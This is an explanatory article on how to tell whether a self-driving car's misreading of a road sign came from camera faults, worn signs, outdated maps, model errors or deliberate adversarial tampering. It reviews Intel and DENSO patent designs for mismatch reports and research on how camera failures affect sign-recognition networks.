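# When a self-driving car misreads a sign: telling component faults from deliberate manipulation

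## What can make a vehicle's reading of a sign disagree with the map?

A vehicle's traffic sign recognition system finds road signs in camera images and works out what they mean. Many vehicles can also look up which sign or speed limit belongs to a given place, either in an onboard map or through an online service, and sometimes the two sources disagree. Pogorelik's patent application *Computer-Assisted or Autonomous Driving Traffic Sign Recognition Method and Apparatus* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which the camera system classifies a sign at a junction as "No Parking" with 98% confidence, while the stored description for that spot is "Stop". Acting on the camera's reading could take the car straight across a junction where it had to stop, but the map may be out of date, and acting on it could make the car brake hard for a sign that was recently removed.

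A sign mismatch is a disagreement between the vehicle's classification of a sign and the sign expected at that place. The stored description of the expected sign is the reference record, and attribution means assigning the mismatch to a cause. Attribution is difficult because a cracked lens, a faded sign, an outdated map, a badly trained network and stickers placed by a saboteur can all produce the same entry in the vehicle's log.

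### From the sign to the decision

A disagreement can start outside the vehicle, with the light coming from the sign. Road signs have a retroreflective surface, which sends headlight beams back towards the car and keeps the sign legible at night. Wear destroys this property. *A Survey of the Inadequacies in Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* (Magnussen, Le and colleagues) summarises a study of signs in Utah in which faded and cracked signs failed the reflectivity standard most often. Such a sign may look fine at noon and be nearly unreadable after dark. Fog, snow and foliage also block some of the light. A round sign that has twisted on its post appears in the image as an ellipse.

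The light then enters the camera. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, listed how each part of a vehicle camera can fail. The lens gathers and focuses the light; gravel can crack it, and dirt, ice or condensation can cover it. The image sensor behind it is a silicon chip with millions of tiny receivers, each of which produces an electrical charge in proportion to the light that strikes it. A converter turns each charge into a number. The receivers register only brightness, so a mosaic of red, green and blue filters covers them and each pixel records a single colour. Dead pixels, spots and stripes arise at this stage. An image signal processor then estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from the neighbouring pixels, suppresses noise, corrects lens distortion and compresses the result. If it skips the colour step,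 the camera still delivers a picture, but without proper colours. Most of the listed failures likewise alter the image without blocking it, and the software that uses the image may get no warning.

That software has to find a sign before it can read it. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Carlton and Eshete, 2023) describes a common sequence in which the software adjusts the colours, selects regions of the image that may contain a sign, then classifies those regions with a deep neural network. Detection can miss a sign or pick out something that only resembles one, such as a speed limit sticker on the back of a van.

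A network classifies a sign by choosing one type from a fixed list, based on shape, colour, digits and any other features it has learned to use. It can confuse similar types. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), which includes experiments with the older image network AlexNet, gives the example of a 20 speed limit sign that was frequently classified as 70. Damage makes errors more likely, since a network may treat the edge of a dent or a strip of peeling film as part of the symbol.

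Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular car models and found that commercial systems commonly store a detected sign's type and position until the car has passed it, however long that takes. A misreading in a few camera frames can therefore stay on the dashboard for the rest of the approach, so an investigator cannot infer how long the disturbance lasted from how long the display was wrong.

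In the last step, the comparison, the vehicle works out the sign's coordinates and retrieves the map record for that spot. The record may be out of date. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which governs the approval of speed-limit assistance in new vehicles, requires manufacturers to offer map updates at least once a year, so a sign put up the day after an update can be missing from a compliant car's map for almost a year. The vehicle may also retrieve an accurate record for the wrong sign. A "No Parking" sign and a stop sign can stand a few metres apart on the same corner, and if the position is off by that much, the vehicle compares a correct camera reading of one sign with a correct map record of the other.

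How the vehicle handles a disagreement depends on its design. For speed limits, *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems* (van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard, 2025) describes camera and map as complementary inputs that a system can fuse. Fusing them can give the driver a more accurate limit, but it makes the cause of a wrong one harder to identify from outside.

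Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink* reports on recent tests of three cars by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research centre. The worst car had the correct speed limit over 91% of the distance driven, which would clear the European threshold of 90%, but at only 74% of the points where the limit changed. The best had it over 98% of the distance and at 90% of those points. *Speed limit warning fail* (Hyde, 2026) reports that the MG ZS showed the wrong limit one time in four. Euro NCAP, the European car safety assessment body, says the hybrid version of that model combines map limits with live camera readings. A wrong figure on such a dashboard could come from the camera, the map, or the rule for choosing between them. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that Thatcham sees room for improvement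 in all three.

### Five candidate causes

An investigator who receives the "No Parking" report has five explanations to consider, and each sends the work to a different place.

A component fault is a defect in the vehicle's own hardware (the camera, wiring, memory or processor) and needs repair. If the defect is lasting, the vehicle will probably misread other signs too until a workshop replaces the part.

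The sign itself may be worn or obscured, in which case a road crew needs to replace it or trim the plants covering it. Such signs are common. Magnussen and colleagues cite a 2016 study that measured 97,314 signs in Utah and found almost 7% of them damaged. The European performance requirements apply only to signs without significant fading, bending, cracking or vandalism, with nothing covering them, in weather that leaves them visible. A pass is therefore little evidence of how well a car reads signs in worse condition.

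The camera may have read the sign correctly if the map's record of it is outdated or in the wrong place. Updating the map fixes this mismatch, while replacing the camera or retraining the network does not.

A model error is a wrong classification by a network that runs as designed on working hardware, with no attack. Developers respond by retraining the network, typically with more images like the ones it misclassified. Vehicles misread speed limits often enough in ordinary traffic that model error is a serious possibility in any reported case. A Belgian road-safety group found that Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). However, a count of wrong limits does not by itself show which came from model errors and which from bad map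 data.

The remaining possible cause is an adversarial input, meaning a sign, light or signal that someone has arranged to make the classifier err, such as a stop sign with a specially printed patch. This calls for a security response: preserving the evidence, removing the object and warning other operators of the same system. Wang and colleagues tried published attacks on cars in 30 combinations of sign, method and vehicle. Of these, 28 had no effect, although an attack could succeed every time against certain functions of certain cars. Those attacks aimed to hide a sign, so the figures do not measure how hard it would be to make a car read "Stop" as "No Parking".

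Causes also combine. A dent that any driver would ignore may cause a network to misread a sign if it was already weak on that type of sign, and then the road crew needs to repair the sign and the developers need to improve the network.

### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineers study whether users can justifiably trust a system to deliver its service. They distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

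If gravel cracks the camera lens, the crack is a fault. The distorted pixel values are an error, and so is the "No Parking" label that the computer then stores. If the car drives across the junction without stopping, that is a failure. If comparing the label with the map makes the car slow down in time, there was still an error, but the vehicle did not fail. Whether something counts as an error or a failure also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. The camera on its own has failed as soon as it outputs a distorted image, but for the vehicle as a whole that image is still an internal error.

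A sign mismatch is evidence of an error in the reading, the record or the matching of the two, but it does not identify the fault. By definition, a fault is something a person has to judge or suppose, and attribution means reaching that judgment. Attribution is harder because some faults lie dormant until the right conditions activate them. For example, a network's weakness on one type of sign does no harm on a road without such signs.

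An external fault can usually do damage only if the system also has an internal weakness, which Avižienis and colleagues call a vulnerability. If a sticker makes a network read a sign as "No Parking" while every human driver still reads "Stop", the sticker exploits a flaw in that network. The error then has two causes, the sticker and the flaw, and removing the sticker leaves a flaw that another sticker could exploit.

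### What a confidence of 98% means

The 98% in the example looks like evidence that the camera was right. It is weaker evidence than it looks. A typical classifier computes a raw score z for every sign type on its list and converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

If the list has three entries, with raw scores of 6 for "No Parking", 2 for "Stop" and 0 for "Yield", the formula gives about 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%. Subtracting 100 from all three raw scores leaves the percentages unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between the scores. A sign that resembles nothing on the list can therefore still get 98% for the closest entry.

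The network also uses only the image it receives. If a failing sensor has altered that image in a way that favours "No Parking", the score describes the altered image. Adversarial inputs are a harder problem, because an attacker often finds the pattern by searching for whatever raises the score of the wrong class, so a high score may be a result of the attack.

Developers can check whether scores are calibrated, meaning that of all readings with a score of 98%, 98 in 100 are right. Even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't show how likely the camera is to be right in a mismatch report, because these reports include only readings that disagree with the map. If, for illustration, 20 of 1,000 readings scored at 98% are wrong, and the map is wrong at 10 of the 1,000 places, then roughly 20 mismatches come from misreadings and 10 from map errors. The camera was wrong in about two thirds of these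 reports, although every reading had a score of 98%. If the map were wrong at 50 places instead, the camera would be right in most of the reports. The chance that the camera is right in a mismatch report therefore depends on the accuracy of the map as well as the score.

### Where the error entered, and whether anyone intended it

Attributing a disagreement means working out where the error entered and whether someone caused it deliberately. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to both. The error may have entered at the sign, in the camera, in the computer, in the network or in the reference record.

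Avižienis and colleagues classify faults by these criteria separately, and one of their examples shows why. Somebody warms a computer's memory with a hairdryer until it makes errors that let software break the security rules. A technician would correctly trace the errors to the memory, as with an ordinary hardware defect, even though an attack caused them.

It is also a mistake to assume that deliberate damage to a sign is an attack on self-driving cars. In the Utah study, people had caused at least 22% of the sign damage on purpose, but presumably very little of it had anything to do with self-driving cars. If someone sprays paint on a stop sign to deface it and a car then misreads it, a deliberate act has caused the misreading, but nobody attacked the car, so the sign belongs with the worn and obscured ones.

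Every location allows an innocent version and a hostile one:

| Where the error enters | Nobody meant to mislead the vehicle | Somebody did |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and surroundings | Fading, snow, foliage, ordinary graffiti | A patch or projected light designed to mislead the classifier |
| Camera | A crack from gravel, condensation | A light aimed at the lens to spoil the image |
| Computer | Ageing parts, cosmic rays, power surges | Heat applied to the memory to cause errors |
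| Neural network | Too few training images of a sign type | Malicious code or training data planted during development |
| Reference record | A late update, wrong coordinates | A false entry planted in the map |

Physical tests on the car, the sign and the map can narrow down which row of the table a case belongs in, but the column depends on a person's intent, and much of the evidence for that is outside the vehicle.

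## What do proposed mismatch reports record, and whom do they blame?

The car has usually driven on by the time anyone looks into a sign mismatch, so investigators depend heavily on what it saved. Two American patents describe in detail what a car could record and do when its reading of a sign disagrees with a stored record. In the patent behind the "No Parking" example, the car collects evidence without naming a cause, while in the other it tells its driver that somebody attacked it.

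The chipmaker Intel owns the first design. The patent record for *Computer-Assisted or Autonomous Driving Traffic Sign Recognition Method and Apparatus* lists Intel as the applicant for US patent 11,900,663, granted on 13 February 2024. Nagao and Kashani (2020) describe the second design in *Systems and methods for avoiding misrecognition of traffic signs and signals*. The American subsidiary of the car-parts supplier DENSO patented it on 22 September 2020 as US patent 10,783,389. A US patent expires on its fourth, eighth or twelfth anniversary if the owner has not paid the fee due by then, according to the USPTO's *Official Gazette of the United States Patent and Trademark Office* (2024). Intel's patent therefore cannot lapse over an unpaid fee before February 2028. DENSO's is still in force only if the company paid its first fee by September 2024.

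The two documents show what engineers have proposed, but not whether any car contains either system. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but doesn't require the owner to build it.

### From a reading to a report

Intel's process starts when the camera delivers one or more images of a sign. A neural network classifies the sign and passes on its type, a confidence level and three coordinates. The third is the sign's height, which is needed because several signs can hang on one post. A coordinating program then sends the location to an online sign service, which returns the reference record for that spot. To save queries, the car may keep a copy of the records for a region or for routes it often drives. That copy can go out of date separately from the service's database, so two cars at the same junction could have different records of which sign should be there.

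Next, an anomaly detector compares the reading with the record. The published application, *Computer-Assisted or Autonomous Driving Traffic Sign Recognition Method and Apparatus*, bases the detector's decision on the number of anomalies and the network's confidence, but gives no formula or threshold for combining them. If the detector treats high confidence as evidence that the camera is right, a sticker that raises the "No Parking" score to 98% also makes the detector more likely to accept the wrong reading.

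One of the claims allows the reference record to be an earlier machine classification of the sign. The comparison then tests whether the reading has changed, not whether it is correct. If a network had misread a sign the same way from the first day, the two readings would match and the car would report nothing.

If the detector finds an anomaly, another program gathers the relevant data and writes the report. The car can then show the occupant the camera's picture on the navigation screen, ask whether the sign is a stop sign or a "No Parking" sign, and add the answer. The sample report has these fields:

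| Field | Entry in the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Detected sign | "No Parking", 98%, at (X, Y, Z) | The neural network |
| Expected sign | "Stop" | The sign service or the car's own copy |
| Source image | The picture of the sign | The camera |
| Potentially malfunctioning components | No specific component given | Sensors, control units and other subsystems |
| Occupant's answer, added later | "Stop" | The driver or a passenger |

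The car sends the report to the sign service, the manufacturer and the authorities, which may include the police or a transport agency. The sign service checks whether its record needs correcting. The manufacturer adds the data to the images it uses to train the network. The authorities verify who sent the report and, if they find it reliable, can send a crew to restore the sign.

These remedies suit an outdated map, a model error and a worn sign. Nobody in the process inspects the car, although the report has a field for components that may have failed. The manufacturer's remedy can also introduce a new error if the cause was something else. Suppose the council has replaced the stop sign with a "No Parking" sign and the map is out of date. If the manufacturer treats the expected sign as correct, it will train its network to read a "No Parking" sign as "Stop". The occupant's answer could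 prevent this, but there may be no answer.

### What the sample report leaves open

Intel's design includes a component field but no rule for deciding whether a component listed there caused the error. If the camera logged a brief voltage drop ten minutes before the car reached the junction, the camera would belong on the list. But to blame it, an engineer would have to show that the drop changed this image enough for the car to read "Stop" as "No Parking". An empty field doesn't rule out a hardware fault, because a processor can produce a wrong value without triggering an alarm.

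Pogorelik suggests that manufacturers could also use the component data to find out whether several vehicles of the same type are especially vulnerable to certain altered signs. That would help them improve that model of car, but it would not explain an individual misreading.

The design also treats dirt and sabotage alike. Its main example is a dirty 80 mph sign that the network reads as 50 mph. Pogorelik calls this an "adversarial" sign and wants the system to cope with altered signs whether or not anybody meant harm. That makes sense for driving, because the car needs the correct limit in either case. But if a manufacturer counted the "adversarial" signs that its cars reported, the total would include signs that were merely dirty, and an agency that took "adversarial" to mean deliberate tampering would overestimate the number of attacks.

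The occupant's answer is probably the most useful part of the report for identifying the cause. If the occupant looks at the sign and answers "Stop", the map is probably right, and the error arose somewhere between the sign and the network's output. The cause could still be a failing camera, a computer fault, a model error, a patch or a worn but legible sign. If the occupant answers "No Parking", the most likely causes are a map error or a position error that made the car retrieve a neighbouring sign's record.

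The question offers only two answers, though, and neither is adequate at a corner where both signs stand side by side. It also appears with the camera's picture, so an occupant who looks only at the screen is judging the image instead of the sign. Also asking whether the picture looks like the sign outside would help reveal a damaged image with little extra effort.

A more serious gap is that the process starts only when the network classifies a sign. If the network misses a sign, the car makes no comparison and files no report. In tests that Wang and colleagues ran on commercial cars, some attacks made signs undetectable to some vehicles, and others made nonexistent signs appear (UC Irvine, 2025). Intel's reports could include the phantom signs but would omit the hidden ones. DENSO's checks have the same limitation. A car could close the gap by checking the map for signs ahead and reporting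 any it fails to see, but it would then also report signs blocked by parked lorries.

### A report that names an attacker

Nagao and Kashani start from an attack on the car's electronics. An attacker might plug a device into the diagnostic port (the socket mechanics use to read fault codes), put a CD with hidden instructions into the player, or exploit a wireless connection. Malicious signals then travel through the car's internal network and change entries in a training database, so that the car mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Nagao and Kashani assume that the neural network consults this database while the car is driving. Trained networks normally work from stored numerical weights, so an attacker would have to change those weights or wait for the car to retrain itself on the altered data. They do not list stickers or other changes to the sign itself as threats.

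To catch such tampering, a verification program compares each reading with up to four databases. The first holds the physical characteristics of each type of sign, such as the red color, white letters and eight sides required of a stop sign. The second lists known signs by their GPS coordinates, and the third lists the signs at places such as intersections. The fourth holds regional signs and customs, as well as rules added by the developers, such as one that a speed limit sign in a residential area cannot show more than 25 mph.

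A reading has to pass the checks in turn. The program skips the customs check if the customs database has no entry for the car's location, but it doesn't skip the GPS check when the GPS database has no entry. A correct reading of a new stop sign therefore fails if the GPS database does not list the sign yet. A correct reading of a 30 mph sign on a residential street would also fail if the sample rule applied there.

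After a failed check, the car alerts the driver and switches off its autonomous functions until a technician has serviced it. In the patent's description, the alert is about a misidentified sign "and/or" a potential malicious attack. The claims, which define what the patent legally protects, are more definite. Under the first, the car disables at least some of its autonomous functions and tells the driver that it "has been modified by a malicious attack from an unauthorized device".

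The program has no evidence for that statement. It has found only that a reading disagrees with a database or with the expected look of a sign. It has not searched for a foreign device, compared the installed software with the original, or tested the camera.

In most cases the statement would be false. If the camera no longer reproduces colours properly, a stop sign may fail the test for red, and the car does need a workshop. But in the patent, the technician removes malicious signals from the network or its training database, so the camera may not get repaired. If the sign has faded or the map is out of date, the technician has nothing to repair on the car, and the next car with the same system will fail at the same spot. If the cause is a model error, the technician may reinstall the same software with the same weakness.

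A sticker designed to fool the network is a harder case. The driver is right to suspect an attack, but the attacker altered the sign, not the car. The alert would be fully correct only if somebody had tampered with the vehicle's electronics or data, which is one of several kinds of adversarial input.

Nagao and Kashani also describe a more forgiving version, in which the program adds up the matches into a score and compares it with a threshold. If all four databases count equally and the new stop sign matches two of them, it scores 50%, which passes a 40% threshold but fails a 60% one. A well-chosen threshold would prevent some false alarms, but it would not improve the explanation, because a low score has as many possible causes as a single failed check.

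Even rare errors would set off many of these alerts. If, for illustration, one comparison in 1,000 failed for innocent reasons and failures were independent, a car would have about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of passing 1,000 signs without a failure. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, about 63,000 would lose autonomous functions at least once over those 1,000 signs. If attackers had tampered with ten cars in the fleet, the alert would be true for at most those ten. Real failures cluster at particular signs, so some cars would go longer without an alert, while others would get one on their regular commute. Even so, an accusation based on any single mismatch would nearly always be wrong.

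### How an attacker could use the lock-out

An automatic lock-out also gives attackers a new way to disrupt self-driving cars. Without it, an attacker who alters signs has to find a pattern that makes a network misread them in a useful way, and the published attacks rarely worked on the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested. Under DENSO's first flowchart, any mismatch between the camera and the database is enough, so an attacker could put up an ordinary stop sign where the database lists none. The camera would read the sign correctly, the GPS check would fail, and the car would switch off its autonomous functions. The attacker would need no knowledge of the network and no access to the car.

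A car that locks itself out also stays that way until a technician has seen it, even if the police remove the fake stop sign ten minutes later. If the car had only obeyed the sign, it would have stopped once and could then have driven on. If 500 cars with this system drive past in a morning, one sign could send 500 fault-free cars to workshops, each with a message naming an unauthorized device as the cause.

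A bad map entry could have the same effect without anybody visiting the road. If the database lists a sign in the wrong place, or an attacker deletes its entry, every car that uses the faulty record and reads the sign correctly will fail the check. The number of reports might then persuade people that a clerical error was a coordinated attack on a whole fleet.

After a lock-out disables the autonomous functions, a person at the wheel can normally keep driving, but a robotaxi with nobody at the controls might not be able to move at all. Nagao and Kashani describe an alert to the driver, but no procedure for bringing a driverless car to a safe stop.

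A lock-out is still reasonable when the car has good evidence of tampering. If someone has altered the network, every later reading is suspect, and a car that ignores the warning could kill somebody, which is far worse than a trip to the workshop. But a single mismatch is poor evidence of tampering.

Waiting for several mismatches at different signs would be an improvement. At the same illustrative rate of one failure in 1,000, the chance of three or more failures among 20 signs is roughly one in a million if failures are independent. An attacker on the roadside would then have to alter several signs along the route. But failures are often not independent. A broken camera, fog or an outdated map of a new housing estate could easily produce three in a row. Repeated mismatches are a reason to distrust the car's readings for the time being, but they don't show that anybody tampered with it.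 The rule would also miss an attacker who had altered the network to misread only one rare type of sign.

A better trigger for the accusation would be evidence from the car itself, such as an unknown device on the diagnostic port or software that no longer matches the manufacturer's original. Without such evidence, the car could respond to a mismatch by slowing down, asking the driver to take over for that junction and saving the data. An attacker could still use a fake sign to delay cars, but only until they had passed it.

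### Checking a reading against other cars

Both patents start from one car and one stored record. Another approach is to collect readings from many cars, which already helps keep maps current. In *Road sign recognition*, the digital mapping company HERE describes its commercial service of this kind. When a car's front camera detects a sign, the car sends the value it read to the cloud. Once input from other road users confirms a new value, the service creates a small map update and sends it to vehicles. In a related HERE patent application, *System and method for verifying road narrows signs*, Stenneth, Bernhardt and colleagues (2024) propose validating a road sign from observations tied to its location.

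This arrangement reverses the presumption in DENSO's design. When a reading disagrees with the record, the service assumes the record may be wrong and waits for more readings before changing the map, so one car with a dirty lens should not be able to change it. The protection is weaker if many cars use the same neural network, because a sticker that fools one of them may fool all of them. The service would then update the map with the misreading, and later cars would find no mismatch between camera and map.

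Confirmation by other cars is a good way to maintain a map, but a speed value alone is of little use to an investigator. If ten cars report 80 where the map has 50, the limit may have changed, or the sign may have a sticker on it. An image of the sign would often show which.

Inventors are still seeking patents on automatic verdicts. US application 18/003,289, which was under examination in 2026, covers a method that determines whether an output is adversarial and notifies another component. According to Prosecution Insights, the examiner rejected several of its claims as an abstract idea. That rejection concerns what can be patented and is not evidence of how well the method works. An investigator who received a notice labeling an output "adversarial" would also need the data behind that label to check it.

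### What a useful report would contain

The gaps in the two designs suggest a minimum list. Each item helps to separate explanations that Intel's sample report would leave mixed together.

| What to record | What it helps to find out | In Intel's sample report? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images from before, during and after the misreading | Whether the camera altered the picture, and for how long | One source image |
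| The processed image that the network received | Whether the error arose during image processing | Not listed |
| Scores for the other likely sign types | Whether "Stop" came a close second | Only the top score |
| Versions of the software and the network | Whether engineers can reproduce the error | Not listed |
| Results and times of component self-tests | Whether the hardware was working at that moment | Only suspect components |
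| Timestamps and the margin of error in the position | Whether the car looked up the right sign | Only coordinates |
| Version and source of the map record | Whether the record was out of date | Only the expected sign |
| Readings of the signs just before and after | Whether the problem travelled with the car | Not listed |

The raw image matters because the car processes an image before classifying it. If the raw image shows a clear stop sign and the processed one does not, the error probably arose during processing. With both images and the exact software version, engineers can also run a replay test, in which they feed the saved image to hardware known to work.

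Raw images are large but feasible to store. A camera with eight million pixels and 12 bits per pixel produces about 12 megabytes per uncompressed image, so ten images need about 120 megabytes. The car could send a short notice at once and keep the images until it has a cheap connection. It would have to protect them from being overwritten until then.

The software entry should include a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the installed files that changes if anyone alters them. This would test DENSO's hypothesis directly. If the fingerprint differs from the manufacturer's, the software has changed, whether deliberately or by accident, and the technician knows to examine it. A match makes lasting tampering with those files unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a device that injected false signals while the car was driving. The car should compute the fingerprint in a part of the system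 that an attacker can't easily reach, because altered software could report the expected fingerprint.

The report should give the times and results of the last self-test before the misreading and the first one after it, because a camera that passed a test in the morning may have failed by noon. Even two passes do not prove that the hardware worked in between, since a transient fault, which vanishes after one event, can occur between tests.

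A mismatch report needs separate timestamps for the image, the position and the map query. At 50 km/h a car travels almost 14 metres per second. If the clocks in the camera and the positioning system differ by half a second, the car may place the sign seven metres from its true position and could retrieve the record of another sign on the same corner. An investigator with only one timestamp for the whole event cannot detect this error.

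The car's readings of nearby signs take little storage and are often informative. If the car correctly read the dozen signs before and the dozen after this one, a cracked lens becomes less likely, though a transient fault or a weakness on this type of sign remains possible. Other cars' readings of the same sign would help further, provided each report names the camera model and network version, because cars with identical equipment can make the same mistake.

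A report should also separate observations, such as "the camera read 'No Parking' and the map has 'Stop'", from conclusions, such as "malfunctioning camera" or "malicious attack". Conclusions need their own field, along with the evidence for them. That field should start as "cause unknown", and the driver should first be told that the cause is unknown.

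## How does a failing camera change a sign reading, and can the vehicle tell?

A camera that has stopped working will rarely cause a sign mismatch, because it gives the car no reading to compare with the map. Most camera failures still produce a picture, though. Ceccarelli and Secci used an engineering procedure called failure mode and effects analysis to catalogue 26 camera failures. Only two of these, water inside the camera and an image processor that does not respond, always leave the car without a usable picture. The catalogue gives no credible estimate of how often each failure occurs, because there is too little data.

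### What each failure looks like

All the traces below come from that catalogue, except the one in the last row. How long each trace lasts depends mostly on the nature of the fault.

| Part | Failure | Trace in the picture | At the next sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | Poor focus, or a broken vibration damper | Soft edges | Still there, until repair |
| Lens | Crack or scratch | A line or a more complicated pattern | Still there, but harmless unless the sign lies behind it |
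| Lens | Condensation or ice | Halos or crystals | Fades as the lens warms up |
| Lens | Dirt or raindrops | Spots or small circles | Stays until somebody cleans the lens or it dries |
| Lens | Flare from the sun or a lamp | Coloured spots along a straight line | Changes when the car turns |
| Lens | Faulty shutter or iris | Too dark or too bright, up to fully black or white | Usually still there |
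| Image sensor | Dead pixels | Black dots or lines | Still there, at the same pixels |
| Image sensor | Banding | Parallel lines, clearest in dark areas | Present while the fault lasts |
| Colour filter | Filter not working | Wrong colours or none | Still there, until repair |
| Image processor | Skipped colour reconstruction | A greenish mosaic of single-colour pixels | Present until processing recovers |
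| Image processor | Skipped noise reduction | Grain | Present until processing recovers |
| Image processor | Skipped correction of colour fringes | Coloured halos, mostly purple, around objects | Present until processing recovers |
| Mounting | Lost calibration | Often none | Similar position error each time |

Damage to the camera appears in the same place in every picture, while damage to a sign moves with the sign. If saved pictures of three different signs all have a thin line through the same pixels, the line is on the lens or the sensor. If the line appears only on the stop sign and grows as the car approaches, it is on the sign. This comparison takes little effort, which is a good reason to save pictures of the neighbouring signs as well as the car's readings of them.

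Dust on the sensor produces much the same spots as dirt on the lens, and a broken vibration damper produces much the same blur as poor focus. Cleaning the outside of the lens is a simple way to narrow down the source of spots, because any that remain must be further in, where removing them may take a specialist. The picture will not show whether mud on the lens was splashed there by a lorry or smeared there by somebody.

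Lost calibration is harder to spot because the picture can look perfect. Calibration gives the car the measurements it needs to convert a position in the picture into a position on the road. *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* covers three kinds of calibration. Intrinsic calibration describes how the lens projects the scene onto the sensor, extrinsic calibration describes where the camera sits and which way it points, and temporal calibration aligns the camera's clock with those of the other sensors.

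A camera that has lost its extrinsic calibration may still read every sign correctly, but the car puts the signs in the wrong places. If a knock turns the camera sideways by 5 degrees, a sign 40 metres ahead seems to be 3.5 metres too far to one side. If the camera tilts up or down by 1 degree, the car's estimate of that sign's height is off by 70 centimetres, which could be enough for it to confuse two signs on the same post. The car may then look up the wrong sign's record, as it would after a positioning error. Repeated mismatches between readings and records where several signs stand close together would suggest a fault in the camera's mounting.

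### Thirteen failures and three networks

In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) tested how much these failures affect sign reading. They simulated 13 failures on every picture in three public collections of sign pictures, from Germany, Belgium and Italy. Most failures came in several strengths or patterns, such as 8 levels of brightness and 36 smears of dirt, which made 103 configurations in total. They then tested three networks on the damaged pictures, AlexNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV2, which had been trained to classify signs only on undamaged pictures.

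All three networks are old. AlexNet dates from 2012 and MobileNetV2 from 2018, so the results are better evidence of which failures do harm than of how often a car sold in 2026 would misread a sign.

The task was also easier than real sign reading. The pictures were close-ups, so the networks did not have to find the sign first. The networks sorted the signs into eight or nine broad categories, such as blue rectangular signs, and confusing two signs in the same category did not count as an error. Mistaking a 20 limit for a 70 would probably have been scored as correct, though errors like this matter most to a driver. The accuracy score also gives every error the same weight, regardless of how harmful it would be.

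On undamaged pictures, the best single network read 99.35% of signs correctly in the German collection, 99.72% in the Belgian and 96.03% in the Italian. Every failure lowered these scores except uncorrected colour fringes, which the best network for each collection tolerated well. Banding lowered accuracy on the German pictures by 3.09 to 4.69 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Brightness errors, broken lenses, ice and noise did the most harm.

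The first of these includes extreme cases at the ends of the brightness scale, where the picture was almost black or almost white and a person might not have recognised the sign either. In a follow-up, *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, the same team (Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2023) found that brightness values between 0.3 and 1.5, where 1 is normal, made little difference, but accuracy fell dramatically outside that range. Noise could be just as destructive. On the German pictures, InceptionV3's accuracy fell to about 12.5%, which is what a network would score by guessing among eight categories, once the noise reached 0.6 on the team's scale, which went up to 5.

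Failures this severe should be fairly easy for a car to detect, since a program can identify a nearly white picture by averaging its pixel values. Mild failures make it harder to find the cause of a misreading. A few faint bands may cause the network to misread several more signs in every hundred without setting off an alarm. If one of those signs is the stop sign in a mismatch report, an investigator who looks only for obvious damage will probably blame the network.

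### Why several frames are better than one

A car takes many pictures as it approaches a sign, so it does not have to rely on just one. Atif and colleagues therefore repeated the test with groups of three frames. In the German and Italian collections, these frames came from one approach, and in the Belgian collection, three cameras took them simultaneously. A network scored each frame separately for eight categories, and a second, simpler classifier then chose a category from all 24 scores. K-nearest neighbours usually did best for this second step. It finds the most similar sets of scores in the training data and picks the category that most of them belong to.

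With the right network, groups of three frames gave 100% accuracy on the undamaged pictures in all three collections. They also gave 100% on the German pictures under six of the failures: blur, colour fringes, condensation, dead pixels, dirt and skipped colour reconstruction. The improvement was smaller elsewhere, and on the Belgian and Italian pictures a single network with three frames reached 100% only for colour fringes. Atif and colleagues found no significant improvement for the four most harmful failures.

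A simplified calculation helps explain both results. Suppose a network misreads 5% of frames, the errors are independent, and the car takes a majority vote among three frames. The vote is wrong only if the network misreads at least two of them, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The experiment used a learned rule instead of a vote, but the principle is similar. But if the errors have a common cause, the advantage disappears. A faulty iris that makes one frame almost white will do the same to the next two, so the car gets the same wrong answer three times.

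A crack in a real lens lies between these cases, because the sign moves across the picture as the car approaches. For example, a camera might have 32 pixels per degree, and a sign might be 75 centimetres wide and stand 3 metres to the side of the car's path. At 60 metres, the sign is about 23 pixels wide and 90 pixels from the centre of the picture. At 15 metres, it is about 90 pixels wide and 360 pixels from the centre. A crack 30 pixels wide could hide the whole sign in an early frame and miss it in a later one. In the experiment, each simulated crack lay over the close-up in every frame, so the sign could not move out from behind it. Combining frames may therefore help more against real cracks than the published results suggest.

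Adding more networks helped less reliably. Two or three networks reading the same single frame usually beat one, but with groups of frames the extra networks sometimes made the result worse, probably because one network read a frame correctly while another misread it and passed on misleading scores.

To help investigators, a car that combines frames should save each frame's score as well as the final reading. If two frames scored "Stop" and one scored "No Parking" with high confidence, something changed during the approach, and the "No Parking" frame is the one to examine.

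### Training on damaged pictures

In the follow-up study, Atif and colleagues instead trained the same three networks again on a mixture of undamaged pictures and pictures covering all 13 failures. The new versions did much better on damaged pictures. On the Italian collection, the hardest of the three, adding only the dirty pictures to MobileNetV2's training raised its accuracy for the worst dirt pattern from 74% to 96%. Ice remained difficult, and even the best network trained on all the failures fell to 89.4% accuracy on the Italian pictures with the worst ice pattern, because the ice covered large parts of the sign.

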